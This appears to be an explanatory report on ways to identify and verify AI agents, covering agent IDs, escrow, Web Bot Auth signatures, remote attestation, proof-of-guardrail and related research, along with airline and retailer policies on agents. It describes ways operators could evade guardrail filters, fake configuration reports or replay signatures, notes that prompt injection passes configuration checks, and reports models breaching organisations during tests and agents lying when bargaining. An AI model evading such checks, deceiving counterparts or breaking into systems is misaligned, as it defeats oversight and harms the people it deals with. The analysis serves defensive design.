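A thief with a stolen ID could send spam or carry out cyberattacks in someone else's name. If investigators rely too heavily on IDs, they may accuse the innocent owner, who may not have the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. An owner could also lend an ID or use it to buy something for someone else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Lending puts the owner's reputation at risk, but it is difficult to stop people from passing on what they buy.

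IDs also reduce anonymity, even when they don't include the user's name. Businesses could record which IDs they encounter and build a profile of each user's preferences, as they already do with cookies. Governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an agent. Identity binding raises similar concerns, and Chan and colleagues say it could discourage whistleblowing and may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

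For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experimentation with IDs. They would start where agents can have large effects, such as making financial transactions or contacting people. They would let services slow down agents without IDs but not exclude them. This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the race to the top, which depends on uncertified agents losing business.

### Commitment devices

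Another approach is to change what an agent gains by cheating, so that its counterpart doesn't have to judge its character. Chan and colleagues discuss commitment devices, which are mechanisms that enforce commitments, such as legal contracts and escrow. In escrow, a third party holds money until both sides have done what they agreed to.

Suppose both sides of the prisoner's dilemma place a deposit worth 3 in escrow, and either side loses its deposit if it exploits the other. Like the marketplace fine described earlier, this makes restraint the better choice against a restrained counterpart. It also makes restraint the better choice against an unrestrained one, because exploitation then yields −2 instead of 1, while restraint yields 0. Any deposit above 2 would have the same effect, and neither side needs to know who the other is, what model it runs or whether it is honest.

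But the escrow service needs to know whether one side has exploited the other. It can confirm that the rice arrived, but it usually can't tell whether the seller's agent lied about the lowest price it would accept. Escrow works best against cheating that leaves evidence, and both sides have to trust the service to hold the money and judge the evidence fairly.

Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money automatically when set conditions are met, can replace the escrow service in some cases. The counterpart can read the contract before agreeing to it. Unlike the programs in the previous section that read each other's code, the agents can keep their own code secret, because only the contract has to be readable. Chan and colleagues point out that many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and that a smart contract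 can't enforce these agreements without a reliable digital source for those facts.

A commitment device can also fail if one side can switch it off. For example, if the commitment is a change to the agent's own weights, the user could shut the agent down. An agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to something the user doesn't want. Agents that become better at cooperating with each other may do so at the expense of outsiders, including people who can't use the same technology.

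Chan and colleagues also describe rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. Two users could agree beforehand to reverse a trade between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. This could cover some of the deception that escrow misses, but only if the monitor can detect it.

Certificates and commitment devices can support each other. An issuer could more easily certify that an agent has a tool for using escrow or smart contracts than that it is honest. The relying party would then insist on a deposit against the kinds of cheating that the escrow service can detect.

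### How far later designs have come

Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different organisations communicate, uses a simple ID called an agent card. An operator publishes the card as a short file at a standard address on its website, listing the agent's name, its skills and how to connect to it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that the operator can sign the card, but no third party vouches for the model's origin or the agent's conduct, so a dishonest operator can publish false claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis which found that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

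AgentDID, the system that Xu and colleagues built, adds third-party issuers. Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain, along with its public keys. Issuers then provide verifiable credentials, which are certificates in a standard format, after examining the agent's claims:

- To confirm who controls the agent, the issuer checks a trusted registry or a website whose ownership it can verify, and asks the controller for a signed statement.
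- To confirm the model, it sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the claimed model leaves in its text.
- To confirm the tools, it sends a test query to each one.
- To assess capabilities, it runs standard benchmarks and records the scores in the credential.
- To confirm compliance with regulations, it needs suitable qualifications, for example in data protection.

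These procedures answer some of the questions that Chan and colleagues left open, but they can miss a great deal. An operator could forward the watermark prompt to the claimed model and run its agent on a different one. Test queries can show that an agent has the tools it lists, but not that it has no others. The design and its security proof also assume that issuers do their work correctly.

When two agents meet, AgentDID adds a live challenge to the usual check of signatures and credentials. The agent might have to summarise a passage, look up the date and calculate a digital fingerprint of the text, all within a time limit. The two agents can also compare fingerprints of their conversation so far. These tests show that the agent is working and hasn't lost track of the conversation, but an exploiter's agent could pass them as easily as a restrained one. Xu and colleagues estimate that registering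 an identifier would cost 88 cents, and it took about 15 seconds in their tests. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents running at once. That delay is acceptable before a large order but too long for agents that make many small deals with strangers.

Other designs build on existing certificate formats. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extra fields for the kind of certificate that websites use. The proposal is one author's draft, not an agreed standard. One field is a trust level from 0 to 4, which measures how much authority an agent has. An agent at level 0 should only read information, one at level 3 may make payments, and one at level 4 may take irreversible actions with human approval. The certificate also lists the actions the agent may perform, but the issuer does not have to check that the list is accurate.

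A relying party has to check both the list and the trust level. In Sharif's example, a procurement agent has permission to make purchases but a trust level of only 2, so a relying party that followed the rules would have to refuse its orders. Even a higher level would show only that the owner had authorised the agent to spend money, not that the agent would treat the seller fairly.

Sharif gives more detail on revocation than Chan and colleagues did. Sharif proposes that issuers should update a certificate's status within 60 seconds of revoking it, and that relying parties should check the status at every interaction. Certificates for short tasks should last between 1 and 24 hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. A "kill switch" signals the platform to stop the agent immediately. As with websites, these measures help only after someone has noticed the problem.

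Drake (2026) uses "trust" in yet another sense in the draft *Agent Identity Registry System*, where an agent's trust tier depends on how firmly its identity is tied to physical hardware. The highest tier requires a security chip with a key that nobody can copy, and the lowest accepts a key stored in software. Each device can support only one identity in a given registry, so posing as a thousand top-tier agents would require buying a thousand devices. Drake separates identity from behaviour and calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". A relying party would be wrong to read either Sharif's level or Drake's tier as a rating for honesty.

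Otsuka and colleagues surveyed about 80 sources on AI identity, including standards, regulations and research, and identified five gaps that no current technology closes. One is that existing systems can authenticate an agent and confirm its permissions but can't establish its intent. Another is the integrity of the agent's identity, since a hijacked agent still has valid credentials and an operator can run hundreds of copies under one identity. Delegation is also a gap, because if one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action. The resources needed to verify large numbers of agents are a further unresolved problem.

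The remaining gap concerns oversight and enforcement. In an industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having independent identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared access keys. Many organisations would therefore struggle to provide the separate ID for each instance that Chan and colleagues proposed. Otsuka and colleagues argue that any requirement strict enough to exclude untrustworthy agents will also exclude legitimate ones whose operators lack the resources to comply. Instead of giving up their agents, those operators may move them to unmonitored channels. The result could be a two-tier system that sorts agents by their operators' resources instead of their trustworthiness. Chan and colleagues had warned in 2024 that agents outside a trusted network could be severely disadvantaged, and that users might have no choice but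 to accept IDs and the resulting loss of privacy.

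## Signed agent identities on the web and the sites that check them

Web companies have begun to deploy a much narrower kind of identity than Chan and colleagues proposed. It identifies an agent's provider, the company that offers the agent to the public, but not the individual instance or its user. Some sites already admit or refuse agents based on their provider, which gives early evidence of what relying parties do once they can tell agents apart.

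A program that requests a web page normally identifies itself with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. One of OpenAI's agents uses the name "ChatGPT-User", but any other program can send the same text. A site can also check whether the request comes from an internet address on a list the provider publishes. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that these lists can be confusing, because providers often rent addresses that cloud companies also publish as their own. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, and Major works at Google. Their draft describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets an agent sign its requests so that sites can check where they came from.

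### How Web Bot Auth works

Suppose a shopping agent wants to look up a price in an online shop that it has never visited.

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at an address on its own website.
2. The agent writes its request and signs it with the private key. The signature covers the shop's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was created and will expire.
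3. The shop reads the address in the request, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The shop decides how to treat the agent. In the service that Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes, a site can allow, delay, challenge or block agents with valid signatures.

The provider's ordinary website certificate already shows that the key comes from the provider's domain, so the shop doesn't need a new kind of issuer. But the shop does need to record which address each key came from. Otherwise, a scraper (a program that copies a site's content in bulk) could publish its own key, wait for the shop to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming a reputable provider's address. The shop would find the key among those it had stored and attribute the request to that provider, which would have no way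 of noticing.

The minimum signature also doesn't cover the page address or the content of a request, so it is valid for anything sent to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Someone who captured a signed request for a price could therefore reuse the signature to submit an order. Agents can prevent this by signing the page address and the content too, but the draft doesn't require them to. Patton (2025), another Cloudflare engineer, told a standards mailing list that he and a colleague feared the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which the September 2026 draft doesn't require either.

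There is no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals one, the provider can remove it from its website, but each shop will keep accepting it until the shop's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day in one of Meunier and Major's examples. Sharif's draft for agent certificates would require a much faster response.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is still revising the protocol. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google has begun to sign some of its agents' requests, but advises sites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses and user-agent strings for now.

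### How often agents give false names

The best-known figure on false agent names comes from DataDome, which sells bot detection. Its *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* describes a test in which the company sent requests to 698,214 websites under the name of OpenAI's agent ChatGPT-User. Of these sites, 79.7 per cent let the request through without a challenge and 17.8 per cent stopped it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the agent uses, so the sites could have detected the false name. DataDome included the results in a report with Amazon's cloud division AWS and two other companies. DataDome's account of the test is undated.

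DataDome concludes that about 80 per cent of sites don't verify agents, but its test doesn't support a claim that strong. Many sites show their public pages to anyone and would have let this request through whatever name it carried. DataDome doesn't report sending the same sites a request under an unknown name, which it would have needed to do to measure how much the false name helped. The 80 per cent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many sites the false name fooled. DataDome also didn't try to forge a signature, so the result doesn't show how well Web Bot Auth works.

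Impostors appear to make up a small share of AI agent traffic. DataDome reported in March 2026 that its network had recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February. It identified 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta-externalagent, one of Meta's programs, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, which together equal about 0.3 per cent of the total. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 per cent. The true numbers may be higher, since DataDome can count only the impostors it recognises.

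A name can be unsafe to rely on even when few of the agents using it are impostors. Conditional restraint depends on the false acceptance rate, the chance that an unrestrained agent passes as a verified restrained one. If a site treated a reputable user-agent string as proof of restraint, that rate would be close to 100 per cent, because anyone can copy the string. Impostors would also become more common as the name became more valuable. According to DataDome, many security systems already check well-known agents less strictly, and scrapers exploit this. The company traced one surge of apparent ChatGPT visitors to bots that made 22 requests a second. One of them opened 109 product pages in five seconds.

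### What a genuine provider name shows

Signatures make this kind of copying much harder, but Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider may also use the same key for a very large number of agents running on different models. A signature therefore only partly identifies who is behind an agent, and it doesn't show how the agent is configured or how it behaves.

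Genuine agents can still do harm. DataDome has seen attackers use ChatGPT's infrastructure for SQL injection, which slips database commands into the text a website receives. Attackers have also used Meta's crawler to look for security weaknesses in websites. Such requests could carry valid signatures, because they come from the provider's own systems. A leading provider's name is weak evidence of restraint, because agents have also attacked outsiders without an attacker directing them. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during another test.

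A stable name is more useful for keeping a record of past dealings. Suppose a provider's agent meets the same site three times, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. If the agent is always restrained, it earns 3 each time, or 9 in total. If it exploits the site in the first deal, it earns 5, but the site then withholds restraint and the agent earns 1 in each of the other two, for a total of 7. The agent therefore does worse by exploiting the site, provided the site notices.

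This works only if the agent can't come back under a new name. An agent that could do so after every deal would earn 15, as long as the site was restrained toward newcomers. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a provider can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A large company would lose a valuable reputation by changing its name, but an unknown one would lose almost nothing, so sites have reason to be cautious with agents they haven't dealt with before. The protocol also gives sites no way to warn one another about an agent.

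### Identifying the user behind the agent

Even a well-run provider serves some dishonest users. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban her, which locks out the other three. An AI agent with millions of users creates the same problem on a much larger scale.

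Payment companies address part of this problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. A Visa-approved agent can sign a message to tell the shop whether it is browsing or paying, and can also give the shop information about the customer and the payment. Mastercard has its own scheme, Agent Pay. DataDome expects such protocols to make impersonation very difficult.

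AgentKit, which the identity project World released in March 2026, links agents to a unique person instead. World scans a person's iris and issues a World ID, which is meant to show that they are a real human without revealing which one. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that one user can lend this ID to several agents, and that a site can tell when agents share the same human. AgentKit works with x402, a standard that lets agents pay small sums to use a website. Payment discourages spam, but by itself it doesn't stop one wealthy operator from running thousands of agents.

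If a ticket seller wanted to sell no more than four tickets to each person, World ID would let it apply that limit however many agents the person used. Visa's scheme would be less reliable for this, because one person can have several cards. But if a buyer later disputed the purchase, the payment details would be more useful than proof that some unnamed person was involved. World IDs should also make it harder for a banned user to return as a newcomer, although a user could still borrow or buy someone else's ID. Neither scheme tests how the agent behaves.

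Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, proposed a broader framework called Trusted Agent Delegation in November 2026. Sites could ask for more or less identification depending on the agent's task, and the framework would add ways to track reputation and hold users accountable. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents it as a way to manage automated traffic safely without simply blocking it. One component is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for a single account. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a site can use this ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. In the earlier illustration, the bank could ban the password guesser and go on serving Ezra's other clients.

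Rijo notes that the coalition behind the proposal has not named its members. Both companies leading it also have a commercial interest, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Tools for Humanity would gain from wider use of World ID. The problem they describe is real, however, and the public doesn't expect websites to pay for it. Biometric Update cites a survey of 2,026 American adults in which 65 per cent said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. The survey came from SEON, which sells fraud prevention.

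### Who gets in

Some businesses refuse agents altogether. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would not let outside AI agents book flights. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that an agent now needs prior written permission to use United's website or app, even if the customer has shared a password with it and is supervising it. The ban extends to bookings through travel agencies, and United says it will cancel improper bookings without notice. It has not announced permission for any outside personal booking agent.

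CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United gives two main reasons for the ban. One is security, because customers who share their passwords may expose sensitive information, and an agent could buy the wrong ticket or spend their frequent-flyer miles. The other is federal regulation, which requires passengers to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items. The regulation is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in, but it doesn't explain why they can't buy tickets. The security risk is more relevant to purchases, but much of it falls on customers, and United's terms don't let them accept it.

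Airlines also have commercial reasons to restrict AI agents. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying "I don't want to create another middleman". Airlines already depend on search engines, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies to bring them customers. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said that airlines worry AI intermediaries could eventually ask for payment too, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that fare searches cost airlines money and that United undoubtedly wants to avoid paying for a surge of searches by bots.

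Delta Air Lines can recognise agents when they arrive and will answer their questions about fares, according to its chief executive, Ed Bastian. Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian gave the example of a customer called Lisa. Delta knows who Lisa is but not who her agent is, so it will allow only actions that it knows she wants, such as checking in for a flight. United says agents should not perform check-in. Delta's policy depends on what the customer has authorised, which a provider's signature can't establish. Small (2026) reports in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* that Delta and American Airlines have both indicated that agents may book flights in some circumstances.

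Retailers disagree even about the same agent. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which can use other apps, send emails and make payments. Amazon has blocked it, while Walmart has formed a partnership with Meta, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. Both retailers know who provides Muse, so their different responses must come from how they judge the risks or from their commercial interests.

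Amazon also sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon says Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken an anti-hacking law.

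The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that the court thought Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site through the agent, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

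The lawsuit can continue in the lower court despite that ruling. The ruling dealt with whether Perplexity was likely to have broken computer-hacking laws, and it didn't give agents a general right to use any website. United relies instead on its terms of use and its contract with passengers.

Perplexity argues that Amazon's real concern is advertising, because an agent doesn't look at the adverts Amazon shows shoppers. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant, and a company's security reasons are harder to trust when it competes with the agents it excludes. The reasons may still be sound, and Amazon would be entitled to worry about a program that hid what it was. But outsiders can't easily tell a justified refusal from one that protects the company's business, unless the company applies the same published test to its own agents and everyone else's.

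The effects of AI agents on these firms are mostly still to come. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and Engadget reports that agents placed only 500 food orders and booked four rides. United and Delta also say they see few agents. The firms are therefore setting their rules with little experience of how agents treat them.

These exclusions also weaken the case for signing requests. Meunier and Major want agents to identify themselves openly, but an agent that does so can be easier to block. If a site refuses all outside agents, an honest agent gains nothing by signing, while one that poses as a person using a browser may get in. An agent has reason to identify itself only if at least some identified agents are treated better. Conditional restraint also requires this, but none of these companies has announced that it will admit agents on the basis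 of a record of fair dealing. Under United's rule, an agent with a perfect record would still need written permission.

### Standards for identity and trustworthiness

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has created a group to work on both the identity and the trustworthiness of AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, the group treats the two separately. Identity covers which agent carried out a transaction, which organisation deployed it and which person it represents. Trustworthiness is whether the agent can be expected to stay within approved business and regulatory limits.

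The IETF's working group has chosen a narrower task. Meunier and Major leave authorisation, delegation and trust out of their draft, so each site has to decide for itself how much to trust a named provider. The ITU group plans to develop security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, which would help organisations judge whether an agent is still acting within its approved role. This is more ambitious than checking a signature, and it addresses Chan and colleagues' concern that claims can become outdated while an agent operates. But an agent can stay within its approved role without being restrained, since a company could approve one to bargain as ruthlessly as the law allows. The ITU group scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and its second for January 2027 in Geneva.

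## Proving which model, instructions and safety filter an agent runs

A provider's signature shows whose agent is calling, but the provider can change the agent's model or instructions and keep using the same key. Remote attestation would let a relying party check what is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer that protects a running program from the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying that program. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data.

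*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18 per cent said their organisations used this technology in production and 57 per cent said theirs were testing it. But the paper finds no established framework that protects a whole agent, including its memory, its tools and its dealings with other agents.

### How remote attestation works

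Suppose a wholesaler's agent runs in a TEE on a rented cloud server, and a restaurant's agent wants to know what program it is dealing with before it orders rice. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

1. **Measuring the program.** When the wholesaler loads the program, the TEE calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The hash of the program is its measurement.
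2. **Binding the reply.** The program receives the restaurant's message and produces a reply. It then calculates a hash of the message and the reply together.
3. **Signing.** The TEE puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a key that the wholesaler can't extract from the hardware. The chip maker or cloud company vouches for this key, much as an issuer vouches for a website's key.
4. **Checking.** The restaurant's agent checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the program it expects, and recalculates the hash of the message and reply.

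If the wholesaler changes the program, for example to record a false reply in the document, the measurement no longer matches the one the restaurant expects. If it runs the right program but sends the restaurant a different reply, the other hash doesn't match.

The restaurant's agent therefore has to know the right measurement in advance. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on an up-to-date record of approved software, the quality of the TEE and trust in its manufacturer.

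The restaurant also has to know what the program does. If the program is public, someone can read it, calculate its measurement, and publish the measurement with a description of what the program does. If the wholesaler keeps the program secret, a matching measurement shows only that the same program is running as last time. This is a serious problem for agents because many operators treat their agents' instructions as trade secrets.

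Attestation also covers only what is inside the TEE. Forough and colleagues describe a typical design in which the TEE holds the agent's core program, passwords and working memory, but not external tools or storage. An attested agent could still receive false prices from an unchecked database.

### A public filter around a private agent

Jin and colleagues avoid the secrecy problem by attesting only the part of an agent that the operator is willing to publish. In their system, proof-of-guardrail, that part is the guardrail, a safety filter that blocks the agent's messages or actions if they break certain rules. Without attestation, an operator could advertise such a filter and then switch it off, and users would have no way to tell.

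In proof-of-guardrail, the filter is part of a public program called a wrapper. The operator loads the wrapper into a trusted execution environment (TEE), which computes a hash of it, and then loads the private agent inside the wrapper. Every message to or from the agent must pass through the wrapper, which applies the filter. When the agent replies, the TEE produces a signed document that covers the wrapper's hash, the user's message and the reply. The user can confirm that this reply went through this filter without seeing the agent's instructions or relying on an auditor.

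Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people or other agents on platforms such as Telegram. They used GPT-5.1 as the agent's model and ran the wrapper in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Amazon's AWS offers. Then they tried to cheat in three ways:

- They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials.
- They changed a random byte of the signed document in 100 trials.
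- They changed the agent's reply in 100 trials.

The check detected the change every time. The cryptography should achieve this, so the result mainly shows that it was implemented correctly. The tests didn't cover whether an attacker could find a flaw in the wrapper itself.

The system made the agent 34 per cent slower on average. The signed document took about 0.1 seconds to produce and about 0.005 seconds to check. Most of the delay came from encryption and passing network traffic in and out of the TEE. Jin and colleagues consider the slowdown acceptable for chatbots that talk to people.

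The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because Nitro Enclaves keeps all the software in memory and so needs a larger machine. The difference in dollars is modest, about $4.61 a day instead of 25 cents. A business that handles large orders could easily afford this, but it might be too much for someone whose agent makes a few small purchases a week.

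The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem, because an agent's reply can carry a valid proof even when the filter has made a mistake. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, on a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 59 per cent of its warnings were correct. A second filter, which checks factual claims by searching the web, caught 81 per cent of false claims but took about 20 seconds per reply.

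For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A dishonest operator may also evade the filter deliberately. Because the filter is public, the operator can download a copy and try different wordings until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives users false advice in wording its filter fails to catch, then shows them a valid proof.

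The wrapper may also have weaknesses. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might find a way around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only written instructions from the operator, not code. They also want researchers to agree on which filters and wrappers are best practice, since most users can't judge this themselves.

The experiment also depended on outside companies. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on their servers, and the wrapper contacted them over the internet. The proof showed that the wrapper had consulted the filter, but the user had to trust the company hosting the filter to run the right model.

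Neither of the tested filters would do much to restrain an agent in bargaining. Suppose the wholesaler's agent claims it can't sell a kilogram of rice for less than $1.80, when its real limit is $1.00. The message is polite, and a web search wouldn't reveal that it is false. A better filter could compare the claim with the limit in the agent's instructions. But the operator writes those instructions, so it could enter $1.80 as the limit and privately accept less later. The filter would detect no lie, and the proof would still be valid.

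### Checking an agent against an approved configuration

Proof-of-guardrail does not verify the agent's model or instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes that organisations check both, as well as the agent's tools, whenever one organisation's agent contacts another's.

In ATI, each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. A certificate can include the agent's approved model and tools and a hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions it follows. If the certificate includes these details, the agent must send a signed report of its current configuration with every request. The organisation receiving the request refuses it if the report doesn't match the certificate. Nguyen and Husain reviewed several open-source tools for managing agents in October 2026 and found none that let one organisation check another's agents in this way.

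The tests of ATI used simulated organisations, whose agents did the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They covered 14 kinds of attack, generally with 75 runs of each, using five language models. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows the results for all attacks combined and for those that most directly concern an agent's configuration.

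| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Changing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a harmful version | 79% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

The replacement model did the work it received, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the change. ATI detected it by comparing the model's name with the approved one. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with ATI (92 per cent of the time) as without it (91 per cent). The checks on a request took about 174 microseconds in total, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model usually needs.

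The last row of the table concerns prompt injection. An injected instruction doesn't alter the model, the tools or the system prompt, so an agent that has just read one still matches its certificate. Nguyen and Husain treat this as a separate problem that ATI doesn't try to solve.

These results don't show how well ATI would verify a stranger's agent. In the tests, the organisation that received a request checked its own agent before answering, not the agent that sent the request. All the organisations also ran inside a single program on one computer. The software Nguyen and Husain released does check the sender, but they didn't use it for these tests.

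A more basic limitation is that ATI isn't backed by a TEE. The sender's own machine reports what the agent is running, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect a false report from a machine that an attacker controls. ATI is still useful between organisations that trust each other but worry that someone has tampered with an agent. It is much less useful for conditional restraint, where the relying party mainly worries about the operator, because a dishonest operator controls both the agent and the report.

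Hardware attestation could prevent false reports, as Nguyen and Husain suggest, but the operator would still decide which configuration to approve, and could approve instructions to lie. The restaurant sees only a hash of the prompt, so it can tell whether the instructions have changed but not whether they are fair. To judge their fairness, it would need to read the prompt or trust someone who had.

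### Authenticating outputs without trusting the host

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume that the host, meaning whoever controls the machine an agent runs on, is dishonest. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In their framework, VET, an agent has a public identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each one. The host must attach proofs to each output, which anyone can check against the document.

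Many agents today are small programs that send requests to a large model on a company's servers. The host could forge the model's answer, or take it from a cheaper model. VET can prevent this with what Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, which involves an independent computer called a notary:

1. The host and the notary jointly set up an encrypted connection to the model provider, in such a way that neither can complete it alone.
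2. The host sends its request and receives the model's answer. The notary handles only encrypted data and can't read either of them.
3. The notary signs a record of the encrypted exchange.
4. The host gives the relying party the answer and the signed record. It can hide parts of the exchange, such as its password or its private instructions.

The relying party can then confirm that the answer came from the named provider, and the provider doesn't have to do anything unusual. For less sensitive data, VET can use a TEE as a relay between the host and the provider. This is faster, but the relay can read everything that passes through it, so the host's secrets are only as safe as the TEE.

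Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The relay added at most about 20 per cent to the time a request took. With a Web Proof, the first request in a conversation took 16 to 77 per cent longer than an ordinary one. The 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, mainly because the agent resent the growing conversation each time and the notary had more data to handle. The slowdown was greatest for the fastest models. Agents could limit it by summarising the earlier part of a conversation.

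Grigor and colleagues also built an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It obtained public market data through a TEE relay, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made the trading decisions and Web Proofs verified them. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the model's answers. They preferred the slower method because the requests to Claude contained a password and might contain private instructions. A delay of a few seconds matters little to an agent that trades occasionally, but it would add up over a long negotiation.

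In theory, the host could avoid both notaries and TEEs by proving mathematically that a particular model produced an answer. Grigor and colleagues estimate that this takes around 15 seconds for a neural network with 61,000 parameters (weights), while large language models have billions.

Even with a valid VET proof, the host controls much of what the counterpart sees. If the host hides the agent's instructions, the counterpart learns which provider's model wrote a message but not what the host told the model to do. The host can also withhold outputs. If a seller's agent produces a different message each time it runs, the host could run it 20 times and send only the most aggressive one, with a valid proof that the agent wrote it. VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent either, so the host might be able to present an old message as a new one. Grigor and colleagues propose adding trustworthy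 timestamps to prevent this, and treat full independence from the host as a goal for future work.

### Tying an audit result to the model in use

Knowing which model an agent uses is more useful if someone has tested that model. But a provider could submit one model to an auditor and serve customers a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the same chain of evidence for both the audit and the later service.

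The auditor encrypts the test questions and the program that marks the answers and sends them to a TEE, and the provider does the same with its model. Neither side can see the other's files, so the provider can't train its model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The TEE runs the test and posts the score to a public log, with a signed statement that contains hashes of the model and the test.

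When a customer later uses the model, it runs in a TEE again. Before answering, the TEE calculates the model's hash and stops if it differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the customer's question and the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to prove that the model driving the car had been audited. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

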